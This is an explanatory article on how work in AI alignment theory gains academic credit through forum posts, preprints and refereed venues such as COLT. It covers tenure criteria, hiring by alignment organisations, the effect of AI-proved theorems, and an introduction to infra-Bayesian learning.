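# Academic credit for AI alignment theory: forum posts, preprints and refereed papers

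## Where alignment theory is published and how academic credit works

Alignment theory is mathematical or conceptual work on how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their designers intend, as opposed to experiments on existing models. Researchers publish it as forum posts, preprints and refereed papers. The posts appear on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Preprints are papers that researchers make public, usually on the server arXiv, before or without refereeing. Refereed papers are those that a journal or conference accepts after selected experts have reviewed them. Academic credit is the weight that hiring, promotion, tenure and grant committees give to a piece of work, and it depends heavily on which of these forms the work takes.

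### One theorem in three forms

A theorem by Andrew Critch, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, exists as a post, a preprint and a journal article. It concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The players here are computer programs that can read each other's source code, and each cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that the other will. The two programs seem stuck, because each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

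Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, solves this problem. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P has a proof, each program finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. The system can carry out that reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and the programs cooperate. Earlier schemes had a program check that its opponent was an exact copy, but that test fails if the opponent uses the same strategy written in different code.

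This first version of the argument assumes unlimited time to search for proofs. LaVictoire announced it on LessWrong in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* as the product of an April 2013 MIRI workshop, and traced it to decision theory ideas posted on the same site. LaVictoire and five co-authors put the paper on arXiv (Barasz et al., 2014). Critch then proved a version for programs that stop searching after a fixed amount of work, showing that a proof of cooperation exists within the limit if the limit is large enough.

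Critch set this result as a puzzle in a blog post, with the answer and a link to the paper. Readers of the post learn the theorem and why it is surprising, but have to take the proof on trust. The preprint (Critch, 2016) contains the proof. It was posted on 12 February 2016 and reached its fifth version that August, so anyone can see that Critch had the result by then and can check the argument, though arXiv doesn't show whether anyone has. The refereed version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019), appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* on 2 April 2019, just over three years after the first preprint. Readers can infer from this that an editor and referees who know logic found the proof convincing and the theorem worth publishing as logic, but not that they considered whether it helps anyone align an AI system.

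Preprints are also easy to amend. In 2021 the Barasz paper gained a comment that bounded versions of its results had yet to be proved. Critch's theorem is one such version, so the comment presumably concerns the rest of the paper's framework.

### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Anyone can open an account on LessWrong and write, although moderators screen newcomers. A post appears at once, and whoever chooses to comment does the checking. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is called karma. Authors also accumulate karma from these votes, and users with more karma have votes that count for more.

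The Alignment Forum is a narrower site on the same software and database. It opened in October 2018, replacing the older Agent Foundations Forum. Its founders wrote, in a statement reproduced on the EA Forum, that two decades earlier they might have built a conference or a journal, but that they now expected an online forum to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review.

Only members can post on the AI Alignment Forum without review. According to the Forum's 2021 guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, there were about 50 to 100 members, and doing alignment research for a living was not enough to join. An invitation normally followed only after several members had taken an interest in someone's work. Everyone else could submit a post and wait a few days for a decision, or publish on LessWrong and hope that a member would promote it. Forum posts also appear automatically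 on LessWrong, but the Forum keeps its own karma scores. A post's appearance on the Forum therefore reflects trust in its author or in the member who promoted it, and nobody has taken responsibility for checking its mathematics.

The founders of the Alignment journal, a new refereed venue for the field, say feedback on forums is extremely uneven and that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. Their journal competes with the forums, but the site's own figures support their claim.

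Those figures come from a yearly review, which LessWrong likens to peer review. Each winter, users revisit the posts of the previous year, which are by then one to two years old. A post needs two positive votes to enter a month of discussion and at least one written review to reach the final vote. *Are we full of bullshit?*, the announcement by RobertM of the LessWrong team that opened the December 2025 round, sets out the voting rules. Each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, which fits the formula n(n+1)/2 for strength n. A voter can cast eleven votes at strength 9 or fifty at strength 4, so strong support for one post leaves fewer points for others.

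Users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671 of them. About 4 per cent of the posts (196) received a written review and finished with a positive vote total, and the site chose 50 for permanent display. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted.

Commenters on the announcement doubted that the process finds errors. One objected that it looks for posts worth keeping and doesn't try to refute any. Another saw a perverse incentive. Even a hostile review counts as the one review a post needs, so a critic of an unreviewed post may do better to stay silent. However, if the site features a post, critical reviews with at least ten karma appear beside it. For a mathematical post, then, the review mostly measures whether readers still find it useful a year later, and a false lemma could go unnoticed. The lasting record is a dated page with its comments, which the author can still edit.

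### arXiv

arXiv has distributed papers free of charge since 1991. Its moderators are volunteers with doctorates or equivalent degrees, and *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's description of their job, speaks of "quick checks". They ask whether a paper is in the right subject category and likely to interest professional researchers. If it looks acceptable they do nothing and it goes up. They can turn away work that lacks originality or substance, but they do not referee, and they send the author no comments. Papers typically appear within a day, whereas authors at traditional journals often wait half a year or more, as Scientific American reported.

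A newcomer also needs an endorsement. Under the rules in *Math Endorsement*, arXiv may grant it automatically to someone who has an institutional email address and has claimed authorship of an earlier co-authored arXiv paper. Others need an established arXiv author to vouch for them. The endorser should know the person or look at the paper, but need not verify that the work is correct. For a theorist outside a university, getting endorsed depends mainly on knowing an established arXiv author.

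arXiv removes an announced paper only if the submitter had no legal right to license it, and it keeps the earlier versions of papers that are revised or withdrawn. This makes it a good source for dating papers.

The number of preprints has become a less reliable guide to effort. Boboris (2026) reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 in September 2024, and named AI tools as one cause. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each author to two new submissions a month.

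### COLT and ALT

The Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) is a refereed venue for proofs about machine learning. COLT's *Call for Papers* for 2027 requires every proof, in an appendix if necessary, but reviewers will judge contribution, novelty and significance mainly on the body, which is limited to 12 pages. The *Submission instructions* for Algorithmic Learning Theory (ALT), a smaller sister conference, also require all proofs and warn that reviewers may not read past page 12. So a paper at either conference includes complete proofs, and experts have found the proof outlines convincing, but a reader cannot assume that a referee checked the appendix line by line.

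COLT takes submissions until 29 January 2027 and promises decisions by 3 May, a little over three months later. In the 2026 round, it released reviews on 3 April, 58 days after the deadline, then gave authors a week to reply and reviewers ten days to discuss. ALT was faster, with a deadline of 2 October 2025 and decisions on 18 December. Reviewers at both conferences do not see authors' names, but a senior committee member does.

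Both conferences refuse a paper that is substantially the same as one published in a journal, or one that has appeared at or is under review for another refereed conference with proceedings. These rules do not cover forum posts or preprints, so an author can post an idea first and submit the worked-out paper later. Both conferences publish accepted papers in the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, a permanent open series. ALT also publishes the reviews and the authors' replies for accepted papers, so later readers can judge a paper by more than its acceptance.

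### NeurIPS

NeurIPS is a much larger machine-learning conference that publishes both experiments and theory. Its main track received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025. Authors submit in May and receive decisions in September. Each paper goes to several reviewers, many of whom have their own papers under review. Reviewers need not read the appendices, where long proofs usually appear. Authors state on a checklist whether they have given all assumptions and complete proofs. The proceedings are permanent, and the reviews of accepted papers are public.

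A theorist who submits to a machine-learning conference reaches a wide audience but is more likely to get a reviewer from another specialty. The founders of the Alignment journal complain that these conferences favour short-term capabilities over conceptual understanding and that their reviewers are rushed. Conference workshops are easier to get into, but the founders note that they filter submissions poorly and do not provide a formal publication that counts toward a career.

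### Mathematics journals

An editor at a mathematics journal picks one or two referees who know the paper's subject. They have no conference deadline and usually no page limit on what they should read. Refereeing commonly takes many months and can take more than a year for a long paper. Critch's three years from preprint to publication may include revision or time at another journal as well as refereeing. The referees' reports normally stay private. The published article has a permanent identifier, and if someone later finds a mistake, the journal can print a correction that stays linked to the article.

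Mathematicians expect a referee to take some responsibility for whether a proof is correct, and no one else involved in publishing the paper has time to do so. Referees still make mistakes, and few check every line.

### Why two departments may weigh a COLT paper differently

Pure mathematics conferences consist mostly of talks. Speakers are invited or submit a short abstract, and nobody referees their proofs beforehand, so a place on the programme shows little about a theorem. The American Mathematical Society says in its statement on rates of publication that most mathematical research appears in refereed journals rather than in conference proceedings or books.

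In computer science, by contrast, research moved too fast for the journals, so conferences began to referee full papers and reject most of them. Yearly deadlines push authors to finish and reviewers to report, and receiving submissions in a batch lets a committee compare papers directly. The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, advised tenure committees in a 1999 memo that researchers in the field prefer conference publication, and that counting only journal articles misses much of what a candidate has achieved. Theoretical computer scientists follow that custom, though many also write a longer journal version.

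A computer science department will usually treat a COLT paper as a finished publication at a selective venue, while a mathematics department in the same university may treat it as an announcement and expect a full article to follow. For authors who also need a journal article, COLT allows the paper in the proceedings to be replaced with a one-page abstract that points to an open archival version. It bars them from submitting to a journal only until its decisions are out.

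### Four meanings of credit

People who argue about credit for alignment theory often mean different things by the word.

*Priority* is recognition for having had an idea first. It requires a public, dated record, which a forum post can provide as well as a journal can. LaVictoire's announcement made the cooperation result public before the arXiv version existed. Other researchers' recognition of such a claim depends on whether they read the forum and are willing to cite it.

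*Certification* is assurance from someone other than the author that the work is correct. Mathematics journals offer the most. COLT and ALT offer somewhat less, because their reviewers don't have to read past page 12, and arXiv offers none. On a forum, it depends on who comments. A strong commenter may check a proof more closely than a conference reviewer would, but this only helps later readers who know who the commenter is.

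*Significance* is a particular audience's judgement that the work matters. LessWrong's readers judge it through karma and the yearly review, while learning theorists judge it when they accept papers at COLT. One group can value a theorem that doesn't interest the other.

A *CV line* is an entry that a committee member can recognise and count without reading the work. It is the crudest of the four and depends most on the form of publication. A tenure file, the set of documents a university uses to decide whether to make an academic's job permanent, also contains letters from outside experts, who can explain why an unrefereed result deserves attention. A forum post needs that explanation, while a journal article gets some credit without it, even if nobody on the committee knows the subject.

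## What universities and alignment organisations count when they hire theorists

Tenure criteria affect a university's decision to hire a young theorist, even though the tenure decision comes years later, usually around the sixth year in the United States. A department doesn't want to appoint someone it expects to turn down for tenure. Alignment organisations don't offer tenure and can't wait that long to judge a candidate's ability. Their hiring managers put more weight on having worked with a candidate than on anything the candidate has published.

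### The publication list

Departments differ in how precisely they define what counts as a publication. The computer science department at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs gives a precise definition in its *Computer Science Department RPT Document* (2019), which covers reappointment, promotion and tenure (RPT). It defines a refereed publication as a paper that receives several formal written reviews before acceptance and publication. The paper also doesn't count if the department's committee regards its publisher as predatory, meaning that the publisher takes authors' money and does little real reviewing.

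The definition requires more than one review before publication, which rules out forum posts. A LessWrong post may attract twenty careful comments and a written review a year later, but these all come after publication. A preprint doesn't qualify until a journal or conference accepts it. A COLT paper qualifies, but an article in a mathematics journal might not if only one referee reviewed it.

UCCS's *CS RPT Criteria* (2020) also counts some publications as "significant". A refereed paper qualifies if its venue is in the top 20 of a Google Scholar subcategory for engineering and computer science, or has an h-index of at least 20, meaning that at least 20 of the venue's papers have at least 20 citations each. A paper can also qualify through its own citations.

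COLT should easily pass the venue test. A new journal can't pass at first, however good its referees, because nobody has had time to cite it. Small specialties are also at a disadvantage. Critch's article on Löb's theorem appeared in a journal that logicians respect, but logicians are few and cite slowly, so in this department the article might have to qualify on its own citations.

Other computer science departments leave more to judgement. Saint Louis University (2017) treats refereed papers in selective conferences, journals or edited books as the most important evidence of research quality, and gives quality as much weight as quantity. American University refers its committees to the 1999 memo in which the Computing Research Association defended conference papers, and notes that acceptance rates and impact factors (a journal's average citations per recent article) measure the journal,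 not the article.

In *Scholarship Requirements* (2023), Lafayette College's computer science department explains to the college's tenure committee that conference proceedings are the most common form of publication in the field, except in its theoretical subfields. That exception fits learning theory poorly, since one of its leading venues, COLT, is a conference. A learning theorist with four COLT papers might have to explain the absence of journal articles.

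Some mathematics departments count conference papers. Buffalo State University's department, in its *Statement on Scholarly Ability* (2017), lists conference proceedings among the refereed publications that count as evidence of scholarship, and adds "the more reputable, the better". A COLT paper therefore counts, but how much depends on whether the mathematicians on the committee know of the conference.

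### Letters, citations and grants

Under the University of Hawaii at Manoa's *Mathematics Criteria* (2018), the department's committee and outside reviewers must find a candidate's publication record "commensurate with a mathematics department in a leading research university". It must also appear certain that the candidate will remain productive. The department makes some allowance for people with unusually heavy teaching or service duties, but they still need a strong research record.

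This standard gives a lot of influence to the outside reviewers, who are usually senior professors at other universities. A department tends to choose them from the candidate's branch of mathematics, and many will never have read LessWrong.

The same difficulty comes up earlier, when a department first hires. Committee members can't read every applicant's papers closely, so they begin with familiar signs such as publication in well-known journals. A candidate without these needs someone on the committee, or someone it trusts, to vouch for their work, and the other members can't easily check that judgement. An established professor can do this for a few people but can hardly do it for a whole field.

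UCCS also required candidates to submit their Google Scholar page, or an equivalent list of their papers with citation counts. Preprints on arXiv appear on such pages and can collect citations before any referee has read them, but forum posts usually don't appear. An author who turns a post into a preprint therefore adds it to the list the committee sees, although nobody has checked the mathematics in between.

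Grants are the other traditional measure. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research and that most organisations in the field turn to donors who worry about advanced AI. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder. It had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, including universities. A donor's grant pays for time and students just as a government grant does, but a tenure committee may find it harder to interpret because its members know how government panels choose and may not know how the donor does.

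NYU's *Promotion and Tenure Guidelines for Courant Institute* (2022) cover both the mathematics and the computer science departments. But the people who assess a mathematician and a computer scientist will still come from different fields and bring their own views of what a conference paper is worth.

### Attempts to broaden the criteria

Many senior academics think these criteria are too narrow. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a workshop on the problem in October 2025. The proceedings, *Rethinking Researcher Assessment and Incentives at U.S. Academic Institutions* (2026), report that Marcia McNutt of the National Academy of Sciences said promotion and tenure decisions focus far too much on publications in high-impact journals. McNutt wanted to keep the traditional measures but stop treating them as the whole of a career.

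Keith Yamamoto of the University of California, San Francisco, argued that publication counts, journal prestige and authorship position have nothing to do with the quality of research. That is too strong for mathematics, where an expert has usually spent weeks or months studying a proof before a good journal accepts it. Acceptance is therefore some evidence of quality, even if the journal's name is a crude indicator of it.

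The most relevant reform was at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, which spent four years rewriting its promotion criteria, according to Laurie Leshin, its former president. The new criteria require scholarship to be public, open to critical appraisal and in a form that other scholars can share. It must also have an impact outside the institution, and candidates may demonstrate this in ways the university hasn't thought of yet.

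A post on the Alignment Forum meets the first three conditions, arguably better than an article behind a subscription. Its author would still have to show impact, perhaps by pointing to researchers elsewhere who built on the result. In the three years after the change, the institute promoted three times as many faculty as in the three years before, and six times as many women. This is some evidence that the new criteria made a difference, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. An alignment theorist can learn little from these figures about how a committee would treat an unrefereed theorem.

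Leshin's examples from other universities are further from mathematics. Northern Illinois University and the University at Buffalo changed their policies in 2024 to recognise community-engaged or civic work, and West Virginia University accepts business plans for evaluation. Reformers mostly want to reward work that benefits the public directly, and a proof about idealised agents is hard to present that way.

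Palissery (2026), in *Modernizing Academic Appointment and Advancement*, reports on a second meeting, held by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in November 2025. Participants saw peer review as the gold standard but noted that much scholarly work, such as databases, technical standards and patents, never goes through it. Some doubted that peer review was the best way to evaluate achievement.

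But most of those examples have some other test. Patent examiners read applications, and engineers find out whether a standard works. A theorem on a forum has no comparable test unless a commenter goes through the proof or the author writes it in a form a computer can check. Computer-checked proofs may therefore do more than new promotion criteria to make unrefereed mathematics acceptable, because a committee could rely on them without knowing anyone on the forum. The committee would still need an expert to judge whether the formal statement captures anything important.

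Trueblood, Allison and colleagues (2025), in *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform*, trace the wider problem to the fact that publishing both spreads knowledge and establishes credentials, and what serves one purpose often doesn't serve the other. Alignment theorists feel this more than most because they can pursue the two separately. Within a day, a forum post reaches the people who will use an idea. A refereed paper may follow a year later, mainly for people who will make decisions about the author's career.

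### How alignment organisations choose

The best recent evidence on hiring by alignment organisations comes from MATS Research, part of a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in AI safety. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior people who can supervise. Each supervisor can mentor only a few juniors before quality drops, so even organisations with money to spend hire very few people and look for those who need little guidance.

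A bad hire is expensive under those conditions, so the managers relied most on direct experience of working with someone, or on a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they trusted. They considered this much better evidence than credentials, interviews or publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". They wanted a reference from a mentor who had seen many researchers and could compare them on qualities such as independence and the ability to pick promising problems.

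Teichman calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS chose the organisations, and it has a stake in the finding because its own programme supplies the kind of reference the managers said they wanted. The interviews covered technical safety work in general, much of which involves experiments and large codebases, and Teichman didn't report separately on theorists. Still, the explanation that supervision is scarce should apply at least as strongly to theory, because it is harder to find useful work for a weak theorist than for a weak experimentalist, who can run someone else's experiments.

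Alex Altair, an independent researcher, was recruiting for Dovetail, a small team in agent foundations. This part of alignment theory studies what an agent is and how it should reason and decide. Altair told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone familiar, whereas an unknown applicant is "literally a random person from the internet" and needs vetting. The unknown applicant may well be the better mathematician, but a small team doesn't have the hours to find out.

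Forum posts are one of the main ways for unknown theorists to become known to employers. Someone who posts a result, answers objections in the comments and concedes a mistake gives possible employers some idea of what working with them would be like, which a CV doesn't capture. By the time a job comes up, the employer may have known the applicant's work for two years and not need to look at the publication list.

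Tenure committees generally prefer letters from experts who have not collaborated with the candidate, since a co-author has reasons to be generous. Alignment organisations prefer letters from collaborators, who know how the candidate behaves when a proof fails. A theorist who has spent five years working closely with three people in Berkeley may therefore have ideal references for an alignment organisation but hardly any for a tenure committee.

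The preference for insiders has drawbacks. Transformer's article describes a field where researchers, funders and company staff live and work close together in a handful of cities, and where a few ideas can dominate because everyone trusts the same people. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that one reason safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at machine-learning conferences was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. That may be true of an established researcher, but it overlooks people who might have joined, or disagreed, if they had seen the work.

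Researchers who skip peer review usually say it is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years elsewhere. COLT's timetable supports the first claim. The second applies mostly to experiments on particular models, which go out of date when the next model appears. A theorem about all agents of a certain kind will still be true after three months of refereeing, so theorists have less reason than experimentalists to skip peer review.

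Universities can offer theorists more job security than alignment organisations can. In 2022 Vanessa Kosoy advertised for a mathematician to join her research programme, which aims to prove safety guarantees for AI agents using learning theory. One objection was that the job could not compete with a tenured post. Timaeus, a non-profit that applies a branch of statistics to alignment, later offered researchers and engineers between $70,000 and $140,000 a year for full-time remote work starting in April 2025. Some junior professors earn less than the top of that range. But a tenured professor can spend five years on a problem without making progress and still have a job, while a non-profit has to persuade its donors to keep funding it every year or two.

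### An invented CV

A hypothetical candidate, three years past a doctorate, has a CV listing six forum posts, two preprints and one COLT paper. These nine entries come from perhaps five pieces of work. Three of the posts develop the idea that became the COLT paper, and one preprint is the long version of that paper. The second preprint contains a separate theorem that no referee has seen. Of the remaining posts, two set out open problems and one argues that a popular definition of "agent" is wrong.

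Under the UCCS criteria, the candidate has one refereed publication, which probably counts as significant because of where it appeared. The long preprint doesn't add to the count because it is the same work as the refereed paper. The second preprint will appear on the candidate's Google Scholar page, with any citations, and will count as refereed once a conference or journal accepts it. The six posts don't count as refereed. For a first appointment, one COLT paper and a strong preprint might be a respectable start. For tenure, the candidate would need several more papers, and writing up the material in the posts would be the quickest way to get them.

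A mathematics department with Hawaii's standard would compare the record with those of mathematicians at leading research universities. The COLT paper might puzzle some committee members, and a journal version would help more than a second conference paper. But the outside reviewers can read both preprints, and an enthusiastic letter about the unrefereed theorem could matter more than the COLT acceptance. The theorem's correctness won't be enough if the reviewers can't see why anyone would want it.

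An alignment organisation is likely to ask first whether anyone there knows the candidate. If a researcher on the team spent three months working with the candidate and speaks highly of the work, the CV hardly matters. If nobody knows the candidate, someone may read the post about the definition of "agent", because it shows in fifteen minutes whether the candidate can find a flaw in an accepted idea and say clearly what follows. The COLT paper also helps at this stage, because it shows a busy manager that the candidate can finish a proof to a standard that outsiders accept, which may be enough to earn a trial.

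Spending the next six months on a journal version of the COLT paper would help the candidate most with the mathematicians and hardly at all with the alignment organisation. A six-month joint project with an established alignment researcher would help most with the alignment organisation, but hardly at all with the mathematicians unless it ended in a paper. Conference papers with a collaborator come closest to helping with every employer, so they are a sensible choice for someone who doesn't yet know which kind of job will come up.

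### Daniel Murfet's move from Melbourne to Timaeus

Daniel Murfet was a Lecturer at the University of Melbourne, a post the Alignment Journal describes as equivalent to a tenured professorship in the United States, and worked there on algebraic geometry and mathematical logic. In a profile for the MATS mentoring programme, *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, Murfet writes of leaving academia in early 2025 to direct AI safety research at Timaeus.

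Murfet has explained the change of subject more fully than the change of employer. In *Embryology of AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Murfet and Timaeus co-founder Jesse Hoogland, Murfet explains the change through singular learning theory. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe had found that a deep part of algebraic geometry is central to Bayesian statistics. Murfet, an algebraic geometer, had followed progress in neural networks separately from work until coming across Watanabe's results, which offered a way to work on them. Timaeus uses the theory to study how a network's internal structure changes during training, and Murfet hopes mathematics can help people understand such systems well enough to make sure they are safe.

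The host, Nathan Labenz, also raised Murfet's decision to give up a tenured professorship and asked for the backstory. Murfet began with the Plato dialogue that Timaeus is named after and did not discuss the resignation. Nothing Murfet said there suggests that the move was a response to universities failing to reward alignment work, and a mathematician with a permanent post had already passed the tests that young theorists worry about.

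Murfet built a reputation in algebraic geometry before moving to Timaeus, which therefore gained a research director whose ability other mathematicians could vouch for. Murfet now also sits on the senior editorial board of the Alignment Journal. A theorist who starts on the forums has no such reputation among mathematicians, and may find moving to a university harder than Murfet found leaving one.

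### What a theorem shows about its author

All these employers have treated a new theorem as evidence about the person who proved it, but AI systems have weakened that evidence. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

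An example with invented numbers shows why this matters to a hiring committee. Suppose that 20 of 100 applicants are strong mathematicians, and that before AI could help, 60 per cent of the strong applicants and 5 per cent of the others had proved something new and difficult. That makes 12 strong applicants and 4 others, so an applicant with such a theorem has a 75 per cent chance (12 in 16) of being strong.

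If every applicant had an AI system that can prove theorems, perhaps 90 per cent of the 20 strong applicants and 60 per cent of the 80 others would have a difficult new result to show. Of those 66 applicants, 18 would be strong, so the probability that an applicant with such a result is strong falls to about 27 per cent. Picking a name at random would do almost as well, at 20 per cent. The theorems are as true as before, and some may be better, but they no longer separate the applicants well because the weaker ones now produce them two-thirds as often as the strong ones.

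The real change is probably smaller than in this example, at least for now. OpenAI had not released the model, so applicants could not use it. Even if they could, more than nine in ten of the problems led to no posted progress, so the model would not have guaranteed anyone a result on a problem of their choice. But public models are improving quickly, and a committee hiring in 2027 will read papers written with much better tools than those of 2024.

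It has become easier to confirm that a proof is correct. The Xena Project, a group that promotes formal proof among mathematicians, reported in November 2026 that about 45 per cent of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can check. A committee can be more confident in the arguments of those papers than it could be after ordinary refereeing, but the code does not show whether a human author understood the result. Tenure committees have long treated a refereed paper as evidence of both the truth of a theorem and the talent of its author, and they may now need to assess the two separately.

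In Azimuth's *Interview with Micah Zarin* (2026), the mathematician John Baez recalls being surprised by Zarin's fear that AI would make a career in mathematics pointless. Baez suggested doing mathematics with the help of AI to get past the fear and keep up with developments. That is reasonable advice for someone who loves the subject, but a department would still need a way to choose among the many applicants who follow it.

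Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026. At a press conference after the award, Tsimerman announced a move to OpenAI to work on AI safety. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reports that Tsimerman considers AI safety the most important issue of our time. The Alignment Journal, where Tsimerman is an adviser, still lists the Toronto professorship alongside the OpenAI job. This case is weak evidence about ordinary hiring, because a Fields Medal already establishes mathematical ability and this one was for work plainly done by people.

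For everyone else, employers will probably look harder at abilities they can't judge from a finished proof. Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and judgement about what to work on to become more important. Most of the technical organisations thought that people who can start new lines of research would become more valuable within two years. They also reported that senior engineers get more out of AI tools than juniors do, because they notice when the code is bad. A theorist who can see that an AI system has proved the wrong lemma would have a similar advantage, although the interviews were about software, not proofs.

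This should favour methods that alignment organisations already use, such as three months of joint work or an hour at a blackboard with someone who keeps changing the assumptions, because it is hard to fake understanding in either. Universities already test candidates in a similar way in the job talk, and could give it more weight. The benefit to forum posts is less certain. They can show how someone chooses problems and responds to criticism, but AI systems write both proofs and fluent posts, so a reader may learn more from a long exchange in the comments than from the post.

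The written criteria will take time to catch up. Those at UCCS date from 2020 and those at Hawaii from 2018. The Ohio State University mathematics department's criteria, *Appointments, Promotion, and Tenure* (2026), were approved on 15 June 2026, less than four months before OpenAI posted its manuscripts. Committees can adapt sooner by asking outside reviewers what the candidate contributed and whether the candidate can explain it.

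A difficult proof posted to arXiv before 2025 almost certainly came from a person, because no AI system at the time could have produced it. Theorists who posted their results there years ago, mainly to establish priority, now also have evidence that they did the mathematics themselves. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2026 can't get that evidence, even by publishing in a journal.

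## Infra-Bayesianism: from forum posts to a COLT paper

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began posting about infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making, in August 2020. Unlike Critch's theorem, which stayed much the same between blog post and journal, the theory changed a great deal before a conference accepted part of it. The COLT paper, which came out nearly five years after the first posts, leaves out the theory's name and most of its original purposes, and has new theorems.

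Appel posts as Diffractor. The opening post, Diffractor and Vanessa's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel with writing everything up and turning proof sketches into proofs.

### Hypotheses with gaps

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, gives each a probability, and raises the probability of those that predict its observations well. Each hypothesis is a complete probability distribution over everything the agent might observe. Proofs that such an agent will learn to act well usually assume that one of the hypotheses is true, an assumption called realizability.

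Kosoy and Appel objected that this assumption fails for any agent in the real world. The world contains the agent itself and perhaps other agents more complex than it, so no hypothesis simple enough for the agent to compute can describe the world exactly. The agent may still be able to learn some of the world's properties. In their example, every other bit in a stream is 0, and an agent can learn and use this pattern even if it has no idea how to predict the remaining bits.

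An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore the set of all distributions that have some property. In the example, the property is that every other bit is certain to be 0, whatever happens to the rest. The agent does not assign probabilities to the distributions in the set. It values each action at its lowest expected payoff under any of them, and picks the action with the highest value.

The sets are convex, which means that a set containing two distributions also contains every weighted average of them. Adding these averages never changes the worst case, because the expected payoff under an average of two distributions lies between the expected payoffs under the two.

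Researchers in the field of imprecise probability already studied such sets, which they call credal sets. Kosoy claims that infra-Bayesianism is novel because it combines them with the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn by trial and error from rewards.

### A courier with two routes

In an invented example of the method, a courier chooses every morning between the ring road and the town centre, and earns 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. Under a hypothesis called Clear, the chance of arriving on time is between 0.6 and 0.7 on the ring road and between 0.4 and 1 through the centre. The chances can change daily within those limits, in any pattern, even in response to the courier's earlier choices.

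The worst cases are 0.6 for the ring road and 0.4 for the centre, so the courier takes the ring road. A Bayesian who considered every value in each range equally likely would compare the averages, 0.65 and 0.7, and drive through the centre. That is the better choice if traffic in the centre is good as often as it is bad. But if traffic there stays at its worst, a courier who keeps driving through the centre can expect to be on time on 40 days out of 100, compared with at least 60 on the ring road.

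The courier may not know which hypothesis is true. Suppose that under an alternative called Roadworks, the chance is between 0.2 and 0.3 on the ring road and between 0.5 and 0.9 through the centre. The centre is then the better choice, because its worst case is 0.5 rather than 0.2. After a few weeks on the ring road, the courier can usually tell which hypothesis is true, because 0.6 is far from 0.3. The courier doesn't need to work out why the traffic varies from day to day.

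Regret is the amount that someone who knew the true hypothesis from the start could have guaranteed, minus what the courier, who has to learn it, expects to earn. Under Clear, the guaranteed amount is 60 over 100 days. A courier who spends 10 days in the centre and 90 on the ring road, with traffic always at its worst, expects to earn 10 × 0.4 + 90 × 0.6 = 58, so the regret is 2.

This standard is lenient. If the centre's chance had been 1 every day, the same courier would have earned 10 + 54 = 64, while someone with hindsight would have driven through the centre every day and earned 100. The missed 36 does not count, because 64 already exceeds the guaranteed 60. The COLT paper's reason for this leniency is that in some problems of this kind, regret measured against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode, so no algorithm could do well by that measure.

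Worst-case reasoning need not leave an agent paralysed by unlikely disasters, because an infra-Bayesian agent can give probabilities to sets of distributions, as a Bayesian does to single distributions. Suppose the courier assigns 95 per cent to Clear and 5 per cent to a hypothesis under which anything may happen. The worst case under that hypothesis is 0 on either route. The ring road is then worth 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 and the centre 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, so the courier still chooses the ring road.

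Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, asked in the comments why the agent should assume the worst when assuming the best seemed to give the same results. Kosoy answered that only assuming the worst provides a guarantee. If the agent can learn which hypotheses are true, it will eventually earn at least the worst-case value of each of them.

### Updating and prediction in the 2020 posts

Most of the 2020 sequence deals with harder questions than the courier's, such as how an agent should revise a set of distributions when it learns something. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In another, REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying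 "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent does not know which environment it is in and has no probabilities for them.

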